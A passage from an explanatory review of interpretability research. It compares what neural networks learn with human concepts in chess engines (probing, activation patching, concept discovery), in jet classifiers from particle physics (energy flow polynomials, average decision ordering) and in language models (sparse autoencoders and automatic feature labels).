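They then repeated the probing at every layer and at many points during a million training steps. This produced a grid for each concept, which they call a "what-when-where plot". Since the probing procedure and the positions are always the same, any difference between two cells must come from the network. The cells from earliest in training also serve as a control, since the network has hardly trained by then.

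### What the probes could read

| Concept | How well a linear probe could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Very poorly early in training; r² above 0.75 after 10 layers from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one move | Better and better through the whole depth of the network |
| Threats and imbalance | Best in an early layer of a well-trained network, then much worse |
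| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's bishop | Poorly even at best |
| Each player's piece count | Very well everywhere, including from the raw input |

The result for the total score is the most striking because that score combines many judgements. Accuracy for the total score began to rise after 16,000 steps and levelled off by 128,000. Accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that the bishop pair, one of the exceptions, was clearest very late in training.

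The fall in accuracy for threats and imbalance has at least two explanations. The network may use these quantities in the early layers to compute something else and then discard them, or it may keep them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In either case, a researcher who examined only the last layer would have missed them.

Concepts that the probes failed to find were disproportionately about pawns. This could be a limit of the probes, because the penalty works against any concept that depends on many squares at once, and there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. McGrath and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen with a simple concept. If 64 activations, one for each square, signalled "the queen on this square can be captured", the network would have the complete answer, but a probe would need a weight for every square. The penalty might leave the probe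 with weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger, so r² would be below 1.

The plots from a second training run matched the first, so the results do not depend on one particular set of starting weights. Separate runs still produced different play. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four trained networks gave about 90% probability to the Berlin defence as Black's third move. The other two gave it less than 8% and gave a higher probability to a pawn move. The researchers note that the two replies are about equally good according to chess theory.

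### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions (about 15) where the probe's prediction at layer 10 of the fully trained network was furthest from Stockfish's total score. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

The likely cause is a difference in how the two engines search. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's, and White can recapture. White is temporarily a queen down, or 9 points on the usual scale, but the recapture will make the two sides level. Stockfish extends its search until such an exchange is over, so its evaluation formulas never have to handle a position in the middle of one. AlphaZero's search may stop mid-exchange, so its network has to account for the coming recapture.

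The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's number from activations that apparently also reflect the coming capture, so its errors reveal a real difference between the engines. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that the researchers tried, so they did not search for a striking example. The example also shows why r² alone is a poor summary of how well two features match. The same r² could come from small errors everywhere or from a few large errors of one kind, and only the second would suggest how the learned feature differs from the hand-written one.

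### Correlation and use

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot show whether the network uses a concept to choose its moves, and that the network may contain a different quantity that usually correlates with the human concept. A probe would succeed whether the network contained the concept or the correlated quantity, and testing it on new positions would not distinguish the two cases if the correlation held there too.

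The rules of chess often make it impossible to separate two such quantities by changing one and holding the other fixed, as researchers would in many fields. For example, a queen may be open to capture and unable to move because it shields its king from an attacker. Researchers could end the danger to the queen by placing it off that line, but this would also put the king in check.

Two further results connect the concepts to AlphaZero's behaviour, though only indirectly. In the first, the researchers predicted the network's value output from the concepts themselves:

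predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). When the concepts were just differences in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled after about 128,000 steps near the values that beginners learn. When the concepts were Stockfish's terms, material gained weight from about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The fitted weights show which concepts correlate with the network's value, not how the network computes it.

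The second result comes from Kramnik. Before seeing the other results, he studied random samples of games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. The order in which he saw these abilities develop agrees with the order of the fitted weights. However, his judgments are evidence about AlphaZero's play, and a network could learn to protect its king better without computing anything like Stockfish's king-safety score.

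### Changing the activations

Stronger evidence requires changing the network's activations and seeing how its moves change. Researchers have done this mostly with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns from self-play as AlphaZero does. Its newer networks are transformers that have a separate list of activations for each square.

McGrath and colleagues inferred from the mate-threat probe that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network uses information about future moves. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead to the rook move, its activations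 for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

The test, called activation patching, has three steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct first move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, in which one small change ruins the solution.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

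Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square of the second White move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to turn 50% into about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. Removing it did more damage than removing all 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network at once. This shows that the network uses the information in the selected puzzles, most of which involve a sacrifice. The researchers do not suggest that it looks ahead in every position.

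Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Stockfish 8's formulas to moves instead of activations. They calculated the move probabilities that each layer of a Leela network would produce if the later layers contributed nothing. They then calculated how much each legal move would change a Stockfish term, and averaged these changes, weighted by the layer's probabilities. For example, suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and a sacrifice worsens it by 0.5. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average change of 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.01 pawns. A layer that gives them 90% and 10% has an average change of +0.13 pawns, which means it tends to favour moves that improve king safety.

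Early and middle layers gave more weight to attack, and late layers to safety. This shift sometimes made the network's move worse. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer gave the highest rank to the winning move, which was often a sacrifice, but the final output was a different and usually quieter move. Jenner and colleagues' methods still detected the winning line inside the network in these cases.

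Sandmann and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction that makes the network's moves less cautious. At layer 13, putting less weight on the opponent's threats raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. On a separate set of only those puzzles where the network had dropped the right move, the same change restored that move in 71.7% of cases. Pushing the activations in random directions had a much smaller effect, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing them.

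This is causal evidence that a preference for safe moves leads the network to pass over winning ones, but weaker evidence that the network contains Stockfish's concept of threats. The researchers calculated the direction from the network's final move probabilities, by finding which change in activations would alter the average threat score of its moves. Such a direction exists for any measurable property of moves, whether or not the network computes that property. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than restore lost solutions. Sandmann and colleagues describe Stockfish's terms as proxies.

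### Hand-written rules for single features

Instead of starting from a human concept, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, started from the network. They trained sparse replacements for the layers of a Leela network, which break its computation into thousands of features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They looked at the squares that activated a feature most, guessed its meaning, and wrote a rule for it in terms of the board. They could then measure each feature's precision and recall against its rule:

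| Apparent meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A knight of the opponent's | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| An exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| The square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The match is perfect for the simplest concept and gets weaker as the concepts become more tactical. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to splitting, where several features divide up a concept that people treat as one. The list contains only a selection of interpretable features, so the figures do not measure what share of the network's features has a human description.

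Switching features off showed which ones affected a particular move. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network assigned that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced this preference to features that gave too much weight to keeping a certain pawn on guard. This is only one position, but it fits Sandmann and colleagues' finding of excessive caution.

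Probes for human concepts are also less reliable on unusual positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a large chess transformer for concepts such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached 85% in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this drop as a drift towards "alien" representations. But the deeper layers may have already used the concept or may hold it in a nonlinear form, as with threats and imbalance in AlphaZero.

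Probes trained on ordinary chess were also less accurate on positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The probes may have relied on familiar piece placements that usually accompany a concept, the kind of confounder that McGrath and colleagues had described. But for several concepts, probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse on Chess960, so the network's activations may carry less information about these concepts in unfamiliar positions.

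### Concepts absent from human play

All these comparisons can find only concepts that people have already described. McGrath and colleagues also split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using any human concepts. They could interpret some of these patterns, including a count of the opponent's pieces that can reach each square, but not most of those in later layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, as a linear probe does, but without a human label to predict. Their examples came from AlphaZero's own search, which compares a preferred line of play with worse ones. They looked for a direction v with as few nonzero entries as possible for which

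v·z(preferred line) ≥ v·z(worse line)

in every pair of examples. If the activations are (3, 1, 4) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 5) on the worse one, the direction (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 3 and 1 and satisfies the condition. A direction that works across many positions might represent a reason for AlphaZero's choices.

Such a search produces many candidates, and some will be accidental or already familiar to people. Two filters removed most of these:

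- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and trained it on positions that illustrate the concept. They kept the concept only if this student network then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions of the same kind.
- **Novelty.** They compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and kept directions that the patterns in AlphaZero's games described better.

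They also amplified concepts, adding more of a direction to the activations to test whether it influenced the network's choice of move.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. They learned from examples alone, since nobody could define the concepts for them. The concepts also had no accepted names, and no formulas like those physicists have written for quantities found through a network.

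The improvement suggests that the examples shared something an expert could pick up. But an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may have become better at predicting AlphaZero's style in general without learning the particular concept. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help to distinguish these explanations, although four players would still be too few for a precise estimate.

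The novelty filter also does not show that a concept is new to grandmasters, although the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes what was extracted as "machine-unique knowledge". The filter compares patterns in games, and grandmasters may understand ideas that they seldom get to play or that they reject as too risky. A direction can also pass the filter because AlphaZero combines familiar ideas in an unusual way. A player who studies the examples might then learn when to apply an idea they already had.

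## Particle physics: rebuilding a network's decisions from known observables

In the chess studies, researchers looked for human concepts inside the network. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, instead tried to reproduce their network's decisions from quantities that physicists had defined, without interpreting its internals. This tests whether those quantities can replace the whole network. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, call this kind of interpretation functional because it describes how the output depends on the input. A mechanistic interpretation describes the steps in between.

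### Jets and six observables

When protons collide in the Large Hadron Collider, energetic quarks and gluons fly out and turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. A W boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak nuclear force, often decays into a quark and an antiquark. If the W boson is moving fast enough, their two sprays overlap and the detector records a single wide jet. Such a jet usually has two clusters of energy, or prongs, while an ordinary jet from one quark or gluon usually has one.

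The task is to tell W jets from ordinary ones. Faucett and colleagues used five million simulated collisions, half of each kind, and represented each jet as an image of 32 by 32 pixels that records where its momentum went. They trained a convolutional network on these images. For comparison, they took six observables (numbers computed from a jet) that physicists had already designed for such tasks:

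| Observable | What it measures | AUC on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | The combined mass of everything in the jet, which for W jets peaks near the W boson's own mass | 0.898 |
| D₂, two versions | Energy spread over three directions, relative to two | 0.790 and 0.807 |
| C₂, two versions | The same, with a different scaling | 0.660 and 0.604 |
| τ₂₁ | How much better two axes fit the jet than one | 0.662 |

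A small neural network that combined all six observables reached an AUC of 0.9504, and the convolutional network reached 0.9531. The gap is tiny but about nine times its statistical uncertainty. The convolutional network was either using information that the observables don't capture or making slightly better use of the same information.

### Average decision ordering

To compare the classifiers' individual decisions as well as their AUCs, Faucett and colleagues introduced average decision ordering, or ADO. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one signal jet s and one background jet b, for which

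[f(s) − f(b)] × [g(s) − g(b)] > 0

where f and g are the two classifiers' scores. The product is positive when both classifiers give the higher score to the same jet, even if they are both wrong. Suppose a network and a rebuilt classifier score five jets:

| Jet | Network | Rebuilt classifier |
|---|---|---|
| W jet 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| W jet 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary jet 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary jet 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
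| Ordinary jet 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

There are six pairs of a W jet and an ordinary jet. The network misorders one pair by scoring W jet 2 below ordinary jet 1, and the rebuilt classifier misorders a different one by scoring W jet 1 below ordinary jet 1. Each has an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83, but they order only four of the six pairs the same way, so the ADO is 0.67.

An ADO of 1 means the two classifiers order every pair alike, and 0.5 means their orderings have no consistent relation. Two accurate classifiers will score well above 0.5 because both usually order pairs correctly. If each has an AUC of 0.95 and their errors are unrelated, their expected ADO is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.905.

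### Energy flow polynomials

To rebuild the network's decisions, Faucett and colleagues needed a large supply of candidate observables. They used energy flow polynomials, each of which corresponds to a drawing of dots and lines. A dot stands for a sum over the jet's pixels, with each pixel weighted by z, its share of the jet's momentum. A line between two dots multiplies each term by θ, the angular distance between the two pixels. Two dots joined by one line therefore mean

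Σₐ Σ_b z(a) · z(b) · θ(a, b)

If a jet's momentum is split equally between two pixels 0.4 apart, the value is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the split is 90% and 10%, the value is 0.072, and if all the momentum is in one pixel, it is 0.

Two exponents produce variants of each drawing. The first, κ, applies to z. Setting it to 2 emphasises the most energetic pixels, 0 counts every active pixel equally, and −1 emphasises the weakest. The second, β, applies to θ, and setting it to ½ gives small angles more influence. With 509 drawings, five values of κ and three of β, there were 7,635 candidates, of which 7,545 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

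Theorists usually prefer a κ of 1. If a particle with half the jet's momentum splits into two equal particles travelling in the same direction, their z values still sum to 0.5, but the squares of those values sum to 0.125 instead of 0.25. Physicists call an observable infrared and collinear safe if it is unchanged by such splits and by the addition of particles with almost no energy. Safe observables are easier to calculate from theory. Faucett and colleagues included unsafe ones because some had worked well in earlier studies of jets.

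### The search

The search repeats four steps:

1. Find the pairs of jets that the network and the current rebuilt classifier order differently.
2. Compute each candidate's ADO with the network on those disputed pairs only.
3. Add the candidate with the highest ADO to the list of observables.
4. Train a new small classifier on the whole list, and start again.

In the five-jet example, the two disputed pairs both involve ordinary jet 1. The network ranks W jet 1 above it and W jet 2 below it. One of these decisions is a mistake, but the search would still favour a candidate that makes both. Copying the network's errors as well as its correct decisions is appropriate here because the search is meant to explain the network.

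The large network stays fixed throughout. There are more than six trillion possible pairs, so the researchers looked for disputed ones in a random sample of 50 million.

### A seventh observable

The search started from the six standard observables and selected a drawing with four dots, three joined in a triangle and the fourth attached to one corner, with κ = 2 and β = ½. Adding this seventh observable raised the AUC to 0.9528, which matches the network's 0.9531 within the uncertainty.

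Unlike the chess concepts, which grandmasters could learn only from examples, the new observable has an exact formula that can be interpreted physically. If a jet's momentum lies in only two directions, any three pixels chosen as the triangle's corners include two in the same direction. The distance between those two is zero, so the product is zero. The observable is therefore zero for a perfect two-prong jet and grows as energetic particles appear in a third direction. Faucett and colleagues concluded that physicists had overlooked a useful class of observables. The only observable with κ = 2 that had received much attention was a single dot with no lines, which ignores angles and ranked 5,610th.

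Adding a seventh observable made the rebuilt classifier as accurate as the network but did not make its decisions more like the network's. The ADO was 0.971 with either six or seven observables. The paper lists results for 23 candidates from across the ranking, and the ADO stayed between 0.9712 and 0.9716 whichever one the researchers added.

Two classifiers with these AUCs and unrelated errors would have an ADO of about 0.91. The reported ADO is well above that, so the network and the rebuilt classifier share many of their errors. But the AUCs and the ADO imply that the rebuilt classifier correctly orders about 30% of the pairs that the network gets wrong, and makes about as many new mistakes on other pairs.

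Some of the disagreement may not come from missing observables. When Faucett and colleagues trained a network on jet mass, momentum and 486 polynomials at once, its AUC was 0.9535, slightly above the original network's, but its ADO with the original was only 0.978. It would help to know the ADO between two copies of the convolutional network trained from different random starts. If they also agreed on only about 97% of pairs, the rebuilt classifier would be as close to the network as a second copy is.

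The search also did not single out one explanation. On the disputed pairs, the winning polynomial had an ADO of 0.6207, the next two had 0.6205, and the tenth had 0.6180, differences too small to be meaningful. The third was a count of the active pixels, a version of the particle count that physicists have long used to tell quark jets from gluon jets. Adding the count instead of the new polynomial gave an AUC of 0.9525, and even adding the candidate ranked 3,519th gave 0.9524. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the polynomial improves the classifier by describing W jets more precisely, while the count does so by describing the background of quark and gluon jets more precisely. The results do not show which of these the network does.

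The search did rule out some candidates. The best safe observable ranked 5,531st, and adding it gave an AUC of only 0.9507.

### Starting from mass and momentum

The six standard observables came from years of work by theorists. To find out what the search would build without them, the researchers started again from just the jet's mass and its momentum across the beam:

| Observable added | Apparent meaning | AUC | ADO with the network |
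|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mass and momentum only | 0.9119 | 0.9259 |
| First | Energetic particles at small angles | 0.9382 | 0.9570 |
| Second | Weak particles at wide angles | 0.9458 | 0.9673 |
| Third | Number of active pixels | 0.9476 | 0.9692 |
| Fourth | Departures from one prong | 0.9487 | 0.9712 |
| Fifth | The weakest particles | 0.9504 | 0.9714 |
| Sixth | Departures from three prongs | 0.9523 | 0.9734 |
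| Seventh | Weak particles at small angles | 0.9528 | 0.9741 |

The paper's text gives the starting ADO as 0.9150. With seven polynomials, the rebuilt classifier matched the network's AUC, and its decisions matched the network's slightly more often than before. Its observables are quite different from the theorists' choices. C₂ and D₂ both depend on a triangle that measures departures from two prongs, and the search never picked a drawing of that kind. Faucett and colleagues describe the result as a possible alternative history of their field.

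They also caution against reading too much into the prominence of unsafe observables, which outnumbered safe ones four to one among the candidates. Some safe observables ranked almost as high in the first three rounds.

Because the search picks one observable at a time, it can miss two that are useful only together. A more thorough method trains a new classifier with each candidate in turn and keeps the best candidate. The researchers tried this with a reduced set of 486 candidates and matched the network with six polynomials instead of seven. But the guided search had found all seven of its polynomials before this method finished its first round.

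People also have to supply the candidates. C₂ and D₂ are ratios of polynomials, and the search might not find such a ratio unless someone had included it as a candidate. If a search fails, the network may be using information outside the candidate set, or it may be combining the candidates in a way too complex for a short list to capture.

### Guidance by true labels

If the goal were only an accurate classifier, the search could use the true labels and ignore the network. Faucett and colleagues tried this by choosing the candidate with the best AUC on the pairs that the rebuilt classifier misordered. This version did better in the first round, but its AUC never exceeded 0.951.

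They attribute this to pairs that even an ideal classifier would misorder, because some ordinary jets look exactly like W jets. A search guided by labels keeps returning to these pairs, while a search guided by the network drops any pair that both classifiers misorder, because the two agree on its order.

Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022), in *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, showed that selecting observables using labels can work well with a different scoring method. They kept only the jets that the current classifier scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They added each candidate observable to the list in turn and measured how strongly the extended list depended on the true labels, using distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships. On the same W jets, their method matched the convolutional network's AUC after eight features and then exceeded it.

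Das and colleagues' search had no access to the network, so the features it found cannot be evidence of how the network works. The search also weakens the case for the earlier result. If a search can match the network's accuracy without access to the network, then matching that accuracy with human-designed observables is weak evidence that the network uses them. The evidence has to come from agreement with the network on individual decisions.

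Das and colleagues also applied their method to jets from top quarks, which usually have three prongs. They ran the search five times with true labels and got the same first six polynomials each time, five of which measure three-prong structure. After that the choices began to diverge, and the ninth polynomial was different in every run. The first six were the same again when they replaced the labels with the output of LorentzNet, one of the best networks for this task. They attribute this to the network's accuracy, which makes its output close to the true labels. A search guided by an accurate network may therefore reveal more about the task than about the network.

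The classifier used nine polynomials and three basic quantities, and it kept 30% of top-quark jets while letting through about one in 1,250 ordinary jets. A small version of ParticleNet, a widely used jet network, performed about as well with 18 times as many trainable parameters. LorentzNet let through about one in 2,200 ordinary jets while keeping the same share of top-quark jets, so either the search missed something useful or the candidate set lacked it.

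### Equal accuracy on other tasks

Two later studies used Faucett and colleagues' search and reported the ADO. Collado, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Isolate Muons*, studied muons, heavier relatives of the electron. The task was to tell muons that come directly from a heavy boson from those produced inside a jet. Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson (2022), in *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets*, studied hypothetical jets that consist partly of invisible dark-matter particles. The last column of the table gives the ADO we would expect if the errors of the two classifiers were unrelated:

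| Task | AUC, network | AUC, human-designed observables | ADO | ADO if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W jets | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.91 |
| Muons | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.75 |
| Semi-visible jets (one of six scenarios) | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.805 | 0.63 |

In all three cases, the AUCs are practically equal but the decisions differ. In the muon study, a convolutional network with a lower AUC, 0.841, had an ADO of 0.950 with the best network, so its decisions were more similar to the best network's than those of the classifier built from observables, which was as accurate as the best network. Collado and colleagues note that, as with W jets, several different sets of polynomials did equally well.

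The table's row for semi-visible jets uses 15 standard observables with no polynomials added. In four of the other scenarios, the network was more accurate than these observables, and adding a polynomial closed the gap in only one. Most of the chosen polynomials had a negative κ, so they emphasise the weakest particles, which simulations are likely to model less reliably.

The researchers then removed more of the weak particles from all the jets. In most scenarios the gap shrank or disappeared, but in one it was still 0.021, and adding 200 polynomials reduced it to 0.010. These jets contained an average of 60 particles, so the observables outnumbered the particles they were meant to summarise.

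### Jet classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies more often compare observables with a network's activations. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2025) examines the small version of ParticleNet after training it to tell quark jets from gluon jets. The network averages its activations over all the particles in a jet, which leaves 64 numbers. The researchers found the directions in which these numbers vary most, and a simple classifier given only the first five matched the full network's AUC of 0.902.

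The first three directions resemble quantities that physicists already use. The published figures imply these correlations:

| Direction | Closest simple description | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First | Number of particles | About 0.95 |
| Second | Width of the jet, after removing the effect of particle number | About 0.84 |
| Third | How evenly the particles share the momentum | About 0.68 |

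The third match is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tried various combinations of observables to find a formula that correlated well. They found no match for the fourth direction. The fifth was related to the share of energy carried by charged particles.

A classifier trained on seven observables chosen to represent these directions reached an AUC of 0.884, recovering most but not all of the network's performance. Vent and colleagues also tried about 1,000 energy flow polynomials, which individually matched the directions less well than standard observables did. The researchers point out that a polynomial with a complicated graph has no clear physical meaning. Matching a direction to such a polynomial therefore gives an exact formula that may not explain what the network learned.

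*Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction* (2025) describes a network with physical constraints built in. A weighted sum of polynomials reproduced the network's main direction with an r² of 0.97, and the next two with an r² between 0.77 and 0.89. But the polynomials that contributed most were complicated, with many lines.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports linear probes of another jet network. The probes predicted jet mass with an r² of 0.88 at the input layer and 0.97 one layer later. Ratios such as τ₂₁ were harder to predict and needed more layers. The high score for mass is little evidence of what the network learned in training, since a probe could nearly recover mass from the input.

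*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) goes further and concludes that three kinds of network have "rediscovered" the standard observables. Its evidence includes correlations between those observables and the parts of a jet that explanation methods mark as important. Such correlations can be high even when a network and an observable order many pairs of jets differently, so ADO would be a useful additional check.

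Budhraja, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks*, trained a full-size ParticleNet on quark and gluon jets with a wide range of momenta. In the lowest of five momentum ranges, the number of particles alone gave an AUC of 0.787, six standard observables including that number gave 0.807, and the network gave 0.842. Adding the other five observables therefore gave only about a third of the network's improvement over counting particles, and the results were similar in the other momentum ranges.

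Gluon jets tend to be wider than quark jets. To test whether the network responds to a jet's width, the researchers moved all the jet's particles slightly towards or away from its centre, without changing their number, momenta or types. For jets with a low to moderate number of particles, widening the jet raised the network's gluon score in 80–90% of cases. The effect was weaker for jets with many particles.

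Width therefore affects the network's output even when the number of particles is fixed, which a correlation could not have shown. The effect remained when the researchers recalculated each particle's energy to fit its new direction, so it did not come from giving the network physically inconsistent inputs. The test does not establish which formula for width, if any, the network computes.

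## Language and vision models: extracted features and concepts people can name

Large language models and general-purpose vision models deal with so many subjects that no expert could list in advance the properties they might compute. There is also no formula for properties such as sarcasm or whether a passage is about San Francisco, whereas physicists can compute the mass of any jet and Stockfish 8 can score king safety in any chess position. Researchers therefore usually extract features from the model's activations first and then look for a name for each one.

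Single units are a poor starting point for interpretation because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the activations. The main tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton used to find InceptionV1's missing curve detectors.

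### How a sparse autoencoder works

The few directions that a sparse autoencoder adds up for each input come from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a standard version. For a list of activations x, an encoder computes how active each feature is:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i)

A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the features' directions:

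x̂ = c + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here e_i and b_i are the encoder's weights and bias for feature i, d_i is the feature's direction, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ·[ f₁(x)·|d₁| + f₂(x)·|d₂| + … ]

The squared error favors accurate reconstruction, and the penalty, with strength λ, favors using few features. The penalty includes the lengths |d_i| because training could otherwise make it negligible by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

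Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations exactly using the first two directions, with feature activations of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ. It could also do so using only the third, with a feature activation of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. Because the single feature has the lower penalty, training tends to give a common combination its own direction.

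Many newer versions drop the sparsity penalty. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k most active features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Both versions are trained only to reconstruct inputs accurately from a few active features, so the resulting directions may not mean anything to a person.

### Writing and scoring labels

A dictionary can contain millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical procedure:

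1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to another copy of the model, with 100 test passages. Half of them activate the feature and half are random passages that do not.
4. Ask it to predict which passages activate the feature. The share of correct predictions is the label's score, and guessing gives 0.5.

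Other versions correlate predicted activation strengths with the real ones. Both approaches compare responses, using a written description in place of a hand-designed feature.

The score depends heavily on the choice of inactive passages. Suppose a feature responds to the letters "coff" and its label is "coffee". If 48 of the 50 activating passages mention coffee, two mention a coffin, and none of the 50 random passages mentions either, a model that follows the label will get 98 of 100 right. The test set would need many passages about coffins to reveal the mistake.

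### Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders on a middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On a typical token (a word or part of a word), fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of "dead" features, which never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, rose from about 2% in the smallest autoencoder to 65% in the largest.

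One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. To measure how specific such features are, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating examples per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations fitted the labels very well, and weaker ones less well. The researchers had chosen these features for their simple interpretations, so the ratings don't represent the dictionary as a whole.

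The researchers examined a feature for errors in computer code more thoroughly, by testing rival descriptions of it. The feature responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero, so it was not limited to typos. When they forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

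For a wider sample, the researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random units from the network. The features' labels predicted activations much better than the units' labels did. For 82% of the features they checked, no single unit in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder had not simply found existing units.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rigorously measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. A feature can be fairly specific and still miss most cases, as Lin and colleagues' chess feature for mating squares did.

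### Coffee, coffins and Morocco

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce these results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used existing autoencoders for all 32 layers, each with 32,768 automatically labeled features.

The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, ranging in topic from physics to cappuccino. Amplifying the feature changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness and for hypothetical statements also behaved in line with their labels.

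Other labels failed simple tests:

| Automatic label | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | Responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Responds to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Responds to "exposure" in photography too |
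| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Responds after "cup of" or "drank", even if the drink is poison, but not to "coffee" alone |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Active on nearly 97% of all tokens |

In several of these cases the feature behaves consistently and only its label is wrong. When the researchers suppressed the "coff" feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". "The letters coff" would be an accurate label, but it names a string of characters, and the method is meant to find concepts.

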